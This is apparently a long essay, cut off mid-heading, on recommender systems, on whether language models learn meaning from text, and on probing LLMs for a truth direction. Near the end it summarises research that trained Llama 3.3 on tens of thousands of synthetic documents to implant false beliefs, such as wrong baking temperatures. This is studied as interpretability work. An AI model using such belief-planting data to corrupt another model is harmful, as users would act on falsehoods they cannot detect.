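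This method uses two kinds of information that a click log lacks, the content of the post and the user's own statement, but neither gives the software the reason for a particular reaction. If a fan and a critic of the columnist set the same weights, they would get the same ranking, even though only the fan wants the columnist's posts. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement, and people disagree about what a post expresses. A furious post about cruelty to animals could reasonably get a high score for caring.

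Epstein, who worked on both studies, told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers, which he called "very scary". He suspects that many people value seeing a range of opinions, but says he has no data on this and that it may not be one of the 19 values.

### The case for watching what people do

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones. A stated answer may not predict what a person does, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who says in a survey that he wants more foreign news and then skips every foreign story for a year has given good evidence that his answer was wrong. People also get tired of answering questions.

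*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted to read with one that recommended what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Some of these results are self-reported feelings, so someone who distrusts surveys could distrust them too. The greater enjoyment also shows that giving in to temptation has some value for the person.

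Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan offer a theory of how users' behaviour can mislead even a platform that wants to make them happy. In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective system for making choices, but the platform sees only the resulting behaviour.

A woman opens X to read three posts from friends, each worth 2 points to her. Each further post subtracts 1 point, because she would rather be doing something else. After the third post and each one that follows, she reads another on impulse with probability p, so she reads p/(1 − p) extra posts on average.

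| Feed | p | Extra posts | Total posts read | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Provocative | 0.9 | 9 | 12 | 6 − 9 = −3 |

She reads three times as many posts on the provocative feed as on the calm one, but it leaves her worse off than if she hadn't opened the app. If her reflective system anticipates this, she will stop opening the app, and the platform will lose all twelve posts she would have read. More engagement within a visit can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on which system produced it.

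Under this model, platforms can still use behaviour alongside surveys, because some behaviour is more deliberate than the rest. In a preprint of the Twitter audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention that Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest ways for a platform to detect that it is serving impulse at the expense of reflection. They also cite a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses data on when users return to the site, since coming back is more likely to be a considered choice than reading one more post. Platforms can combine behavioural data with survey answers. Participants at a workshop with experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

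Anger isn't always impulsive, however. The critic may have thought it over and decided that somebody ought to answer the columnist in public. If a survey asked whether he wanted more posts like the columnist's, he might say no because he wishes nobody wrote them, yet still want to see the ones that exist. His return visits wouldn't settle the matter either, because he may open X every morning to see whether the columnist has answered him.

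## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Some feeds now run on software that learned from text before it learned from clicks. YouTube's PLUM starts from Gemini, and X adapted its ranking network from Grok-1. Text contains far more evidence of what people think and feel than a click log does. But an old objection holds that this makes no difference, because a machine handles words only as marks and could never learn what they are about, however much text it trained on.

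### The Chinese room

The best-known version of the objection is in John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which responded to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers can tell that he didn't, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer such questions, using a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, a position Searle called strong AI.

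John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying each one only by its shape. He doesn't know that the papers are a script, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

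The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any program for Chinese and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle argues that a program works only on the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, which he calls syntax, and that syntax alone can't provide semantics, which is what the symbols are about. He accepts that machines can think. He calls the brain a machine and allows that an artificial one with the same causal powers could think too, but he claims that running the right program wouldn't be enough to make a machine think.

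The most common answer is the systems reply. It holds that the man is part of a larger system, which includes the rule book, the notes and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that if processing inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things.

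Searle's answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing running inside him does. The philosopher David Cole questions this by imagining that people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers express beliefs and memories that came from the program, not from Searle. Searle could also run another program whose answers, in Korean, give a different life story and deny any knowledge of Chinese. If anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is a mind distinct from Searle's, so his ignorance doesn't show that nobody understands them. Cole's argument doesn't show that somebody does, either. It doesn't refute the second premise, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

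Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room couldn't know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that they already concede his main point by adding something besides symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of his symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Defenders can answer, as Cole did, that a symbol's connection with hamburgers depends on the relation between the whole robot and hamburgers, and that the man inside doesn't have to be aware of it.

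### The octopus and the dictionary

Forty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker could use the expression to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" means getting from the words to the intent, which concerns a window and so lies outside language. Text contains many examples of e but no i, so they argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

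They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A accepts the answer only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller gave the same problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its reply,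 "You're not going to get away with this!", was no help either.

Bender and Koller use the story to claim that the octopus doesn't know what the words mean and that its ignorance will eventually show. The second claim, a prediction about behaviour, has held up poorly. By 2023, language models could explain new jokes and answer common-sense questions. The octopus had only heard two people chatting, whereas a language model trains on much of the internet, including a lot of text about bears. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks the possibility that a learner could find general rules for producing new replies, as people do with arithmetic. The claim about meaning could still be true, but its supporters can no longer point to failures as obvious as GPT-2's.

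Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained on form alone, and accept that other data could supply some meaning. They discuss a difficult case involving the programming language Java. Suppose a model is trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without access to any running program, and is then asked to run one. Bender and Koller expected the model to fail, on the grounds that the code doesn't include the results of running it. Colleagues pointed out that much of the code does include results, in unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that these tests would help only a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise them.

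Ordinary prose can pair an expression with the feeling behind it, much as a unit test pairs code with its expected result. For example, a novel might read, "'Fine,' she said, furious that he had forgotten again." Bender and Koller could correctly reply that "furious" is just another expression, but that would change the question from whether the text records people's intents to whether words about intents can ever be more than words.

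Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, raised that question in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up a word and find only more Chinese words to look up. They could memorize every definition without connecting a single word to anything in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish Searle's question about understanding from Harnad's question of how symbols inside a system could be about anything without a person to interpret them. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution was to ground a small set of basic symbols in the senses, through an ability to tell things apart and recognise what kind of thing each one is. The rest of the vocabulary could then come from combining symbols.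 Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols, whereas a language model works with embeddings, which are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the grounding problem applies to embeddings too. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and argue that the essential one is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They think a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They also stress that a system could have grounded states without understanding anything.

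### Three accounts of what a state is about

In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Three of the main answers are the information the state carries, the history of selection behind it, and its role in inference.

Fred Dretske developed the information account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he defined a relation called indication:

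R indicates C if, in the right background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in the neighbourhood, but not if squirrels start ringing them too. An indicator in this sense can never be wrong, because a signal indicates something only if that thing is always present when the signal occurs. But people do sometimes mistake crumpled paper in the wind for a cat. To allow for such mistakes, Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which depends on why the system came to use it. Crumpled paper can then mistakenly trigger a state whose function is to indicate cats, just as a faulty heart can fail to pump even though pumping is its function.

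Ruth Millikan relies more heavily on selection. In her account, a state's meaning depends on whatever uses it. The state means the condition that had to hold in the past for that use to bring the benefit that kept the system in existence. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It doesn't have to be a reliable sign, as long as it coincided with danger often enough to make diving worthwhile.

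On the inferential account, meaning depends on how a system's states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version of this account for language models. They say that the octopus story assumes that meaning comes from reference, and that many human concepts don't work that way. Nobody learns what "justice", "prime number" or "quark" means by looking at an example. On this account, the meaning of "resentment" lies largely in its connections with ideas such as injury, blame and apology. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has meanings, since we can't tell from its training data or objective.

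These accounts give different results for the critic of the bicycle columnist. The second number in his embedding, which separated him from the columnist's fan, carries information about who opens rebuttals. It indicates anger, in Dretske's strict sense, only if every reader with that number is angry, and one curious fan with the same number is enough to prevent this. By Millikan's test, training kept the number because it improved predictions of clicks. Its role in inference is very small, since the program uses it only to calculate a score and does not connect it with blame or apology.

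Suppose a language model is predicting the rest of an angry customer's email, and one of its internal states is active when the writer is angry. This state carries information about anger to the extent that anger shows in the wording, so an actor's lines or a joke could activate it when nobody is angry. Training kept the state because it improved predictions of the next word. But it could play a much richer role than the recommender's number does, since it may affect whether the model expects an insult, a demand for a refund or a threat to go elsewhere, and what reply it expects would calm the customer. On the inferential account, a text predictor therefore has a much stronger claim to a concept of anger than a system trained only on clicks.

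A critic can reply that Harnad's Chinese dictionary is also a large network of connections. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related objection that the human network also includes non-linguistic representations, such as the experience of seeing a face go red. A model trained on text has none of these to start with. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, so the models could still lack others.

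### What the frog's state is about

The best defence of the argument from the click is the selection account, which says that a state is about whatever selection kept it for. Andreas's toy encyclopedia showed that a network can carry information that was never named in its training. A defender can accept this and still say that carrying information about something isn't the same as being about it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nobody thinks they are beliefs about rainfall. The defender would say that the recommender's states are only about clicks, because training kept them for helping with clicks.

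Philosophers have long tested this kind of reasoning on the example of a frog. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes. This usually gets it a fly, and frogs that caught flies left more offspring. If a state were about whatever selection rewarded, the frog's visual state would be about offspring, but the main candidates for what it is about include nothing like that.

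Millikan holds that the state means frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander holds that it means roughly "something small, dark and moving". She argues that the frog's visual system can't respond to how nutritious a thing is, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. If someone flicks a small dark pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, the frog has made an error according to Millikan but has seen correctly according to Neander.

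Jerry Fodor thought the example undermined the whole approach. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, selection can't determine which of them the frog represents. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so hearts are for pumping. That doesn't entirely settle the frog's case, because detecting the small dark thing and getting fed were both among the causes of its ancestors' success.

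In the comparison with the two machines, the text example is a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job.

| | Frog | Click-trained recommender | Text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection rewards | Offspring | Correct predictions of clicks | Correct predictions of words |
| What has to be true for the state to help (Millikan) | There is food in front of the frog | The reader tends to open rebuttals | In the story, David wants the job |
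| What the system responds to (Neander) | Something small, dark and moving | Earlier clicks | Earlier words |

The anti-machine argument nearly succeeds for the recommender. The recommender's states don't have to be about the reward, just as the frog's aren't about offspring, but they aren't about anger on either Millikan's or Neander's reading. The second number is about a reader's lasting tendency to click on certain things, which goes slightly beyond the clicks themselves but is far from a motive.

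The text predictor is a harder case because the two readings give different answers. Neander's reading suggests that its states are about patterns of words. Millikan's allows them to be about what David wants, since predictions based on his rivalry with Linda work only if the story gives him that rivalry. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing that training to predict text rewards probable words and so does nothing to discourage a continuation that is probable but false. Later training on human feedback can reward responses for being true or appropriate, and could give the model's states a different function. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that feedback training gives some models the connection with the world they need. This would depend on what the people giving the feedback reward,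 and they may reward answers they like.

Millikan's reading can also produce strange contents. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation causes an inner state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators in the valley. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. For Millikan, the state therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag there, so the state must be about red.

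Recommenders also have a kimu problem, because engineers select them too. YouTube tests new ranking software on live users and can keep the version that raises satisfaction. A state inside that version might have survived because it raised satisfaction, even though the software responded only to what viewers clicked and watched. By Millikan's reasoning, that state could be about satisfaction. If this seems hard to believe, that is a reason to prefer Neander's reading, which should then apply to language models too.

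### Words that already refer

Another reply to the octopus thought experiment relies on the history of the words rather than the history of the model's internal states. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a language model's words may refer to things because of where the words came from.

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) traces one form of it to lectures by Saul Kripke. You couldn't find out which city "Paris" names just by examining someone who says "John is in Paris", however closely, because that depends on how other people have used the name.

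*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy has picked up the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from other people. She never had any contact with him, and her only belief about him is false. She can still use "Peano" to refer to him, because she got the name from a community that used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's training text also comes from such a community, so the model's words may refer in the same way.

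Critics reply that Lucy, despite her ignorance, intends to talk about the person others call Peano, and that the model may have no such intention. If reference requires one and the model has none, its output refers to nothing, just as the word "Peano" would refer to nobody if the wind blew sand into that shape. Unlike the wind, a language model produces the name because of how people have used it, so it seems to fall somewhere between the wind and Lucy. The main disagreement is whether this connection to people's use is enough for reference without an intention.

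Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have answered Harnad's argument better than Searle's. By their reasoning, the Chinese word for hamburger on the slips of paper that leave the Chinese room refers to hamburgers, but the man who copied it still doesn't know what it means.

Their reply also makes a stronger case for text predictors than for recommenders. In a click log, "item 2117" can refer to a particular film because the platform's engineers use that number for it. But nobody writes "angry" or "bored" in the log, so the recommender inherits no words that refer to motives.

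The argument that learning the rules of language is a step toward understanding motives gets much of its support from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suggested in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the meaning of many words is how people use them. If knowing what "jealous" means consists of knowing when to call someone jealous, what usually causes jealousy and what a jealous person might do next, then somebody who knows all this doesn't also need to find a hidden object that the word stands for. A language model that uses the word correctly in thousands of new situations would have learned at least a large part of its meaning.

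Bender and Koller answer that Wittgenstein meant use in the world, not patterns in a collection of texts. One of his own examples supports them. A builder calls out "slab", and his assistant brings him one. A transcript would contain the word but not the slab. The objection is weaker for words used in acts that consist mostly of language, such as apologising, promising and accusing. Much of this happens in writing, so a text records more of the use of "sorry" than of "slab", though it still leaves out the person's facial expression and whether they behaved better afterwards.

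Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the participating language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's proposal to study what is inside these models instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

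### A network that has only seen lists of moves

The real experiment closest to the octopus thought experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

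Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on written lists of Othello moves. They gave it no board, no rules and no information about colours. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that have discs at the start. In the version that later researchers have studied most, a program produced the games by choosing at random among the legal moves. To predict well, the network therefore only had to work out which moves were legal, not how to win.

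The first move of a game shows what this requires. Each square is named by its column letter and row number. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black with discs on d5 and e4. Black plays d3, which traps the white disc on d4 and turns it black. The network receives only the token "d3". White can now legally play c3, c5 or e3. The move c3 is legal only because the disc on d4 changed colour, and the list of moves doesn't include that change.

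The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. As *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarises the results, the probes could recover the whole board. The researchers then altered the activity to change the colour of a disc in the network's internal version of the board, to see whether its predictions would change accordingly. In the example above, changing d4 back to white should have this effect:

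| Disc on d4 inside the network | Moves the network should predict for White |
|---|---|
| Black, as in the real game | c3, c5, e3 |
| White, after the alteration | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

In the experiments, changing squares in this way reliably changed the predicted moves, so the network uses its internal board to predict moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that altering one layer of the network works, but altering several works better. It compares the activity passing through the layers to scratch paper, on which the network gradually builds the board while already using it.

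Later work suggests the result wasn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. Models trained on ordinary text also contain something like maps. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in Llama-2 that correspond to the positions of places and the dates of historical events.

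The Othello network resembles the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, except that all the messages it receives concern one subject. From form alone, it learned to represent the state of the board, which the messages never describe. Bender and Koller can't dismiss the board as part of the language, because they allow meanings to concern abstract worlds such as a computer's file system. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that form contains some information about what lies behind it.

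It also answers the claim that a state shaped only to predict moves must be about moves. Training rewarded only predictions, but the state for d4 helped prediction only when it matched the disc on d4, so by Millikan's test the state is about the disc. Neander's reading makes little difference here, since the list of moves completely determines the board.

A network trained on transcripts of Othello games couldn't pick out an Othello board from a row of objects. Suppose that 64 people in a theatre wore black or white hats and changed them by the rules of Othello. The transcripts would look exactly like those of Othello games, and a network trained on them would learn the same thing. Text can teach a network the structure of a situation without showing which situation with that structure the text is about. We would need to know where the transcripts came from to tell whether they were about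 the board or the theatre, and Mandelkern and Linzen make the same point about words.

Researchers also disagree about how much to conclude from the network's success. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that matching internal states to things in the world doesn't prove that the model represents those things, because different models can have similar internal maps while responding to different properties of their inputs. Altering the network's internal board partly answers this objection for Othello. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) considers the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that language models build world models and so have some understanding of the world. It accepts the claim if "understanding" means only using the board in this way, but does not accept that the network must therefore be able to learn new kinds of distinctions as a child can.

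Othello is also an unusually easy case. The moves are all legal and truthfully recorded, and together they determine the board exactly. An angry email leaves some doubt about what its writer feels, and a click leaves much more doubt about what the user feels.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

A network can also predict well without properly learning the situation its text describes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether networks trained on written routes of taxi rides through Manhattan had learned the street map.

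In one test, Vafa and colleagues checked whether the network treated different routes to the same junction alike. Suppose one taxi drives east and then south, another drives south and then east, and both are now at the same junction with the same destination. Anyone with an accurate map would allow both taxis the same turns from there. A network trained on random routes passed every time when the test compared only the next turn, but only half the time when it also compared longer continuations.

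The researchers also tested detours by replacing the network's choice with another legal one. A driver with a good map can recover from an unexpected turn, while someone who has only memorised common routes may get lost. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games passed, and its play remained almost entirely legal after detours. The network trained on games between championship players failed immediately. One likely reason is that champions rarely make bad moves, so their games contain few of the strange positions that show exactly what the rules allow. People's writing resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because writers mostly say what makes sense in their situation. A language model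 could therefore predict ordinary messages well with only a rough representation of the situation behind them.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) re-examined the taxi case by looking inside the network instead of judging it by its routes. The taxi network trained on random routes contained a very accurate map of Manhattan, including its junctions and the streets between them. Altering the map changed how the network navigated, so the network was using it. The earlier tests had correctly found that the network behaved inconsistently, but the conclusion that it lacked the map was wrong.

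A driver with a perfect map can still get lost if she loses track of which corner she is on. *World Modeling in Transformers* distinguishes representing the streets from keeping track of a position among them. The same distinction applies to a language model's mistakes about people. If a model continues Linda's story as though David wanted to help her, we can't tell from the text of its answer whether it has no representation of his rivalry or represents the rivalry but fails to use it at that point.

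## Whether language models represent truth

The Othello network learned the board from lists in which every move was legal, but language models learn from text that also contains mistakes, lies, jokes and novels. Training rewards predicting a false sentence correctly as much as predicting a true one correctly. On a page about NASA's secrets, the best guess after "The moon landing was a" may well be "hoax". It's therefore puzzling that a model would learn to represent truth.

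Knowing facts helps a model predict much of what people write. A model that has learned where Paris is will better predict encyclopedias, timetables and school essays. This explains why a model would store facts, but not why it would have an internal state that marks a sentence it has just read as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a state helps with prediction because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that has marked the first claim as false can better predict the second.

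To calculate how much this helps, they invented texts with four parts, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "nationality of Churchill", "British". With probability ρ, both answers in a text are correct. Otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible answers, a model that tracks whether the text is truthful saves this much on its prediction of the second answer:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

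A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Even with the smaller saving, a small network trained on the 99 per cent mixture began to separate true texts from false ones after about 7,500 batches of examples. It had memorised the correct answers within the first 1,000.

Llama 3, a language model from Meta, behaves as this explanation predicts. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a factual sentence less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certain-false" occurred together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance, but that label normally means that an event didn't happen, not that the journalist wrote something false.

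"Truth" in the invented texts means the answer that most often follows a subject. The wrong answers were random, so they rarely matched, unlike the consistent errors in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. If most of the texts had given the same wrong capital for France, the network would have learned to treat that capital as the true one.

### Finding a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a state in LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta model. They used thousands of simple statements on separate topics, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

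To find where in the network to look, the researchers asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. Then they replaced parts of its internal activity with the activity it had produced for the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activity at the end of the sentence pushed the answer towards "true". They therefore read the activity at the full stop, by which point the network has processed the whole statement.

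The real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to show how their probe works.

| Statement | True? | Activity at the full stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Yes | (1.5, 0) | 3 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | (0.5, 1) | 2 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada | No | (−0.5, −1) | −2 |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland | No | (−1.5, 0) | −3 |

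The true statements average (1, 0.5) and the false ones average (−1, −0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the truth direction, (2, 1). A statement's score is the dot product of its activity with this direction, which here is twice the first number plus the second. The probe turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). If a new statement about Spanish has activity (0.4, 0.7), its score is 1.5 and the probe gives it an 82 per cent chance of being true.

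The same direction can also steer the network. Adding (2, 1) to the activity for the Chicago statement gives (1.5, 0), which is the activity for the Paris statement. If the network uses this direction to distinguish true statements from false ones, it should now treat Chicago as a Canadian city.

The direction may also reflect something besides truth. Suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how often the two names occur together. "Tokyo" and "Japan" often occur together, so the false statement "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan" might have activity (−0.3, 1.2). Its score is 0.6, so the probe wrongly classifies it as true.

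Adding negated statements to the probe's training data can correct this. True negated statements, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada", contain names that seldom appear together, so they might average (1, −0.5), and false ones (−1, 0.5). With equal numbers of negated and original statements, all the true statements now average (1, 0) and all the false ones (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0), and the Tokyo statement scores −0.6, so the probe correctly classifies it as false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better to other topics. In the two larger versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations.

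The truth probes can't be relying only on how likely the text is. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.85 in plain statements about cities, but −0.63 in negated ones, because the model's most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than guessing where true statements tended to be unlikely.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the direction. They took a direction derived from statements about cities, added it to the model's activity for false Spanish translations, and had the model classify those translations as true or false. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, if the false statements were classified as true as confidently as true statements normally are. In the middle-sized model, adding the direction had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from the activity for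 true statements had an effect of 0.97. The direction for likely text also had effects, of 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because correct translations are nearly always the likely ones. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the probes that the model represents truth separately from likelihood.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what such a state would need before we could usefully call it a belief. They reject the argument that a model can't track truth because it is trained to predict text, for much the same reason that the frog's visual state needn't be about offspring. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

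Accuracy means that the state matches the truth on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with remarks about rain rather than monetary policy. But accuracy on one set of statements isn't enough. An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell was more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but fell to 40–60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not". *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe can learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes.

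Coherence means that the state is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state wouldn't mark both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. A state can be coherent without being about the real world, because the facts of an imaginary world can also be consistent.

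The state that tracks truth is uniform if the same method can read it on every subject. A model could track truth differently for cities and for plants, but researchers would then have to find a new direction for each. They want to train a probe on questions with known answers and use it on questions with unknown answers, which works only if the state is fairly uniform.

Use means that the state influences the model's output as a belief should. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark changed only the model's answers about whether a statement was true, which is a narrower kind of use. Herrmann and Levinstein say there is still no comprehensive test of use, because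 nobody understands well enough how a model turns all its information into an answer.

### Truth or acceptance

The most serious problem they raise is that a probe could get every test statement right without detecting truth. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled to check a probe's accuracy, and the true ones are also widely accepted, easy to verify online and endorsed by scientists. The probe could be detecting any of these properties instead. On disputed questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, a statement can be true without having these properties, but researchers have no agreed answer to check the probe against. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from being "commonly believed".

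Claims that people once believed offer a partial test of whether models represent truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They probed claims that each character would probably have accepted but that we now know are false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. After training on 300 answers in character, the model took on the character's identity in 98 per cent of tests. But on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the old beliefs rose by only 0.05. The truth direction therefore doesn't just reflect what the current speaker would say. It could still reflect what people accept today, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it may track coherence or likelihood.

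Another test changes what the texts accept while the facts stay the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated 40,000 documents that treated a falsehood as established, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. For many such falsehoods, the model then used the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in debate. Its internal activity for the claim also resembled that for real knowledge. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar effect in versions of the language model Qwen3 trained on descriptions of different worlds. A truth direction taken from the original model rated claims from a version's own world above their negations, and claims from rival worlds below their negations.

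The documents worked less well when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity differed between such claims and real knowledge.

These results don't show that the model fails to represent truth. A person who had read only cookbooks that said 450°F would believe them too, and a state that represents belief should follow the evidence even when it is misleading. But the results fit equally well with a state that represents what the training texts accept. We could tell the two apart if a model marked a claim as true because it followed from other facts, even though most texts denied it. The gravity example is limited evidence of this kind, since the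 model's other knowledge limited the effect of the new documents. Texts also distinguish truth from accepted belief, as when histories of science explain that most people once wrongly thought the Sun went round the Earth.

### One direction or several

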